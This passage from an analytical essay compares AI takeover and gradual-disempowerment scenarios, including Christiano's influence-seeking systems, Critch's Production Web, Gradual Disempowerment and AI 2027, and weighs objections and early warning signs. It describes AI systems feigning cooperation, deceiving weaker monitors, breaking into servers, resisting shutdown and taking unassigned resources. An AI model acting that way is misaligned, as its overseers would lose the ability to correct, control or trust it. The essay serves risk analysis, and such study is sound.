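The second premise requires more than a difference in goals. Companies have different goals from their customers and from other companies, and they usually settle conflicts by bargaining or in court. A system whose goal is to keep shops fully stocked conflicts with its retailer only when overstocking loses money. The conflict becomes serious if the system keeps pursuing its goal after people object, but even a system with very broad goals wouldn't necessarily do that.

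Narayanan and Kapoor would object most to the third premise, because they think people can keep capable systems from becoming powerful. Someone has to grant a system power, or it has to take power from people who are using AI to defend themselves. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can gain access that nobody gave them. But breaking into a company's computers gives an agent far less power than directing an industry would, and OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

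Whether a system could keep what it takes depends partly on how hard it is to attack computer systems compared with defending them. Suppose a company has 100 computer systems, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an AI could exploit. If the flaws are independent, there is a 63% chance that the AI can get into at least one system. But if the company's own AI has a 10% chance of finding the intruder each week, the intruder has only about a 0.4% chance of going unnoticed for a year. An attacker that needs only one flaw to get in must still avoid detection every week to stay, which favours defenders who keep looking.

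This helps less if the defenders have worse AI. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap AI to increase both attack and defence, and note that such contests may require the most advanced models. A bank that relies on released models might face an unreleased one that is months ahead. The developer could use its newest model for defence, but if the attacker is a copy of that model, both may have the same goal.

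On the fourth premise, outside review is already slow compared with development. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. METR's review ran from 12 August to 29 October, so Anthropic probably finished at least one new model while METR was still examining the evidence. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy by then.

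But an institution can stop a system much faster than it can report on it. Anthropic's monitor usually checks an action within seconds, and a bank can freeze an account the same day. These responses work if someone recognises the problem and still controls the computers or the money. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a system that gains influence gradually, through actions that each look like ordinary business.

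## Routes that combine adoption and agency

The adoption and agency routes can combine when an AI system pursues its own goal by getting people to give it more control. Suppose a retailer's ordering system has acquired the goal of controlling as many warehouses as it can. It could try to hack its way in, but it might do better by running one warehouse so well that the retailer gives it the next. The retailer's decisions and the system's goal would then both help explain the outcome.

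Published scenarios differ in whether the AI has its own goals and whether people gave it its influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people losing influence to systems that they adopted willingly and that need no goals of their own. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025), a company hands its research to agents that have goals the company never intended. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) is a variation on that story in which such an agent resists being shut down. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has only the goal somebody assigned it, but it takes over the planet without anyone's permission.

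| | No goals of its own | Its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| People granted its influence | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *AI 2027* |
| People did not grant it | The paperclip maximiser | *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* |

A system can move from the top row to the bottom. For example, if the retailer asks for its warehouses back and the system locks the doors, the system has taken influence that people originally granted it.

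The attack on Hugging Face arguably belongs in the same cell as the paperclip maximiser, though on a tiny scale. The main objection to the maximiser itself comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that owners would redesign a robot that misbehaved on small errands. That objection seems good unless a system's abilities increase greatly between one errand and the next.

### Getting what we can measure

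Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts, and the first doesn't require AI with its own goals. Trial and error works well when results are quick and easy to measure. An AI system can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing thousands of messages, but it can't learn in the same way whether Alice's victory would help create the society Bob wants.

People will therefore often score AI systems on a stand-in for what they care about. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report all of them. More patrols would prevent 100 burglaries, while a longer online form would make 300 victims give up on reporting. A system told to reduce reported burglaries would lengthen the form rather than add patrols.

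Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while by improving the measures and banning the worst tricks. As the world becomes too complicated for people to reason about, they will have to automate the corrections too, and score those on something measurable. Eventually companies, police forces and legislatures all pursue their scores skilfully, and people's intentions have little effect on the future.

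He doubts that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and experts could reasonably argue about whether the systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

But institutions have dealt with misleading measures for a long time. Governments already compare police figures with surveys that ask households whether anyone has burgled them, and such a survey would expose the trick with the form. AI should also make independent checks easier. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for questions that no check can answer soon enough, such as whether a change to primary schools will produce wiser adults.

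### Systems that seek influence

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, some AI systems do have their own goals and seek influence to achieve them. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because good performance gets it deployed. At first it would make itself useful and look harmless. It might earn money for its owners, or give officials sensible advice that they keep coming back for.

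Even a small number of these systems could matter if their influence grows faster than that of other AI systems. Suppose they start with 1% of the influence that all AI systems have, and the ratio of their influence to the other systems' grows by 50% a year. They would have more than half after 12 years. If overseers removed a third of their influence each year, their share would stay at 1%.

Christiano thinks such oversight works only while the overseers understand more than the systems do. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem cooperative, they also reward systems that only seem cooperative. Once the overseers are AI systems too, some of them may be seeking influence.

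The transition could then be sudden. When society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave well. A war or cyberattack might cause a few systems to fail, and the disruption would put others in unfamiliar conditions, where they fail too. The transition could also be quiet. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens.

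The weakest step is the inference that because many possible goals would make a system seek influence, training will often find systems that do. Training gradually modifies systems that already work, and Christiano accepts that it might produce systems that roughly do the right thing before they are sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to help them. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, but says he doesn't know how often.

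### Competition that works whoever takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that people can miss the cause of an outcome by looking for a responsible agent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

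His main story is the "Production Web":

1. Companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't buy it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade mainly with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow.
3. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that they have harmed consumers.
4. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
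5. Production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

Critch then varies who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains this in terms of roles. In his account, predicting the outcome means looking at whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, rather than at what a particular firm does.

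The Production Web could therefore go in either column of the grid. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

But competition may not be enough to produce this outcome. A fully automated firm could trade in the same network, produce as efficiently as its rivals and still use its resources as its shareholders wish. It would lose ground only if staying under human control made it less competitive, and how quickly would depend on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One has a human board and grows 15% a year, and the other has none and grows 20%. After 20 years, the first firm still accounts for about 30% of their combined size. If the board slowed the firm's growth to 10%, its share would be about 15%.

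This is a serious objection to the claim that competition leads to extinction whatever the firms want. It is less reassuring for people who own no shares, because a firm can serve its shareholders perfectly and still owe nothing to anyone else.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because they can't function without people. Payment for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Firms need people as workers and as customers, so they mostly make things that people want.

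If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and close human oversight will lose business. Workers will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make it harder for firms to hire people even before AI can do those jobs. As wages shrink, workers' preferences will have less effect on what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose workers earn 60 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output grows to 1,000 units and their share falls to 10%, they earn 100, so they are richer but command far less of the economy. If their share falls to 3%, they earn 30, half of what they started with. Dividends or state payments could make up the difference, but people would then depend on whoever controlled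 them.

Culture has also depended on people, so an idea that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This has limited how harmful ideas can get. AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas without that limit. A minor early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote so much about it that it entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

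Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and to share power with them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems ran the police, other governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. A government might also buy machines that would obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse.

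Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one of these systems to protect people from changes in the others can shift the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Owning the companies may not help for long either. English landowners had a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

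People and organisations can bring all of this about just by following their own local incentives, without any AI planning anything or even being an agent.

### Whether people would notice and turn back

A society would probably resist a slide towards catastrophe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. People respond to what they think is happening as well as to what is happening. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, fear of AI could cause a political upheaval before AI had replaced many people. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity".

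This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss regulation, special taxes on AI and cultural resistance. They expect such measures to be stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may become more powerful. But Jedlička is right that a forecast without strikes, elections and conflict probably misses something important. Resistance makes the future harder to predict, but it doesn't necessarily make people likely to win.

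The change might be hard to notice because it can happen without any dramatic event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and no single defining event. If people did notice, they would still have to agree on what to do while they had the power to do it. Suppose their influence over these institutions starts at 100 and falls by 5 points a year, and they need at least 40 points to reverse the change. They lose the ability to do so after 12 years. If building a movement and passing laws takes 8 years, they have to start by year 4, when their influence is still at 80 and most things seem fine.

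Turning back also becomes harder as people delegate more. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that has handed its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone acting in the world would be an AI that didn't want the change undone and could stop people from undoing it. Such resistance assumes that the systems have preferences about their own future. Without those preferences, turning back would still be enormously disruptive, but the systems wouldn't oppose it.

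So people would probably notice, but they are less likely to act early enough. Past reforms give some hope, though they came from people whose labour, taxes or military service others needed.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, misaligned agents gain power mostly because people keep giving them work. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains agents mainly to speed up its own AI research. By June 2027 it is running 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 to write and test code, and its human researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. Executives are wary of relying on Agent-3 for strategy at first, but its advice on short-term decisions keeps turning out well, so they ask for more, including on how to deal with the government. In July the company releases a cheaper version to the public.

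By September, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, are doing the research at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 has not adopted the goals and rules that OpenBrain wrote for it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a fairly narrow range the company couldn't tell honest answers from impressive ones. Agent-3 helps oversee Agent-4, but Agent-4 is much more capable and can make itself look good to Agent-3. The White House is worried, but more worried about losing to China.

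Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings to their scenario, a "race" and a "slowdown". In the slowdown, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The 2026 variation, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind and explores what happens if Agent-4 resists. The original scenario suggests how it might do so, since even Agent-2 could break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection in OpenBrain's safety tests, though the tests couldn't show whether it would want to. However, officials in the scenario prepare an emergency shutdown for data centres, and an escaped model would need a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide.

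Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that better AI research can't remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory. The story also depends on the agents acquiring a lasting goal that nobody detects in time, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that agents are improving quickly.

The scenario contains enough numbers to check its forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

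| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure involves considerable judgment. The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published graph, which contained an error. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid rise to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

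One of the measures that lagged in 2025 may since have caught up. *AI 2027* implied that AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's central estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 imply that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). The two figures measure different things, METR's is very uncertain, and neither is evidence about the agents' goals.

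### What the two camps agree on

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen found that they agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor more than they expected. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. All five think that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all.

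They expect AI to beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and they think nobody should give current systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They would also like governments to watch for rapid improvement in AI that companies keep secret.

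The five wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. That premise already looks dated, because by the following summer agents could work for hours, and some had broken into another company's computers. Either hours don't count as a long period, or autonomy can arrive well before the other abilities in their definition.

The remaining disagreement is about where strong AGI could come from and how to control it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect companies to automate AI research and then improve AI very quickly. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through feedback from the real world, which limits the pace, and that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They expect controls outside the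 model to manage much of the risk. The other three expect those controls to fail against superhuman systems, so they consider it essential to get the systems' goals right.

### Economies of agents

Most of these scenarios eventually involve large numbers of AI systems dealing with each other. As agents make more buying and selling decisions, the share of trades with no person on either side rises quickly. If agents make half of the decisions on each side, and the two sides are independent, a quarter of trades involve no person. If they make 90% of the decisions, 81% of trades involve no person and only 1% are between two people.

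Critch imagined a very fast version in 2021. A company releases software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build organisations that run without people. These organisations publish true but carefully chosen information about existing companies, which makes the companies more willing to deal with them. Within five months, the organisations have arrangements with almost every major firm. They win over the public with free housing, and later visit some heads of state, bringing armed drones. People grant the organisations most, but not all, of the influence they gain.

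More recent work makes it less clear that such an economy would behave as one force. In the mathematics experiment described by Genewein and colleagues, some agents copied each other's cheating while others organised a boycott. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the leading AI systems belong to rival companies. Rivals might expose each other's misconduct, but they might also agree to divide the gains, and no company could slow down for long without losing its place.

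The law is also an obstacle to an economy that leaves people out. An AI agent can't sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does. Governments could easily keep this requirement, but the people legally responsible wouldn't necessarily know what their agents were doing. For example, a director could be liable for a million trades a day without understanding any of them.

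### Telling the scenarios apart early

The most closely watched measures show how fast AI is improving, but not which scenario is happening. AI Futures Project tracks revenue, benchmark scores, the length of tasks models can complete and how much AI speeds up research. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions they make, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. All of these could rise in every cell of the grid. The observations in the table would better distinguish the scenarios.

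| Scenario | What one might see early |
|---|---|
| Christiano's measurable goals | Official scores improve while independent checks on the same thing do not |
| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Systems with unrelated tasks protect their access or budgets when they think nobody is watching |
| Critch's Production Web | Firms remove people from decisions that their managers would rather keep, and replacing the managers or the software changes nothing |
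| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Governments and firms pay less attention to people in the places where they need them least |
| *AI 2027* | A company's private models pull far ahead of its public ones, and only older models can check the newest |
| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | A model keeps running on computers after their owners try to remove it |
| The paperclip maximiser | A system takes resources that nobody gave it for an assigned task, and stops when someone cancels the task |

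The last row describes a mild case, since a full-scale maximiser would presumably prevent anyone from cancelling its task.

Firms could learn more by occasionally withdrawing a permission. Suppose a retailer removes its ordering system's power to sign contracts for a month. If sales fall and rivals gain, the retailer learns how much it depends on the system and how strong the competition is. If the system looks for another way to sign contracts, the retailer learns that it may have goals of its own. A capable system that seeks influence might comply and wait for the month to end, so compliance would be only weak evidence that it has no such goals.
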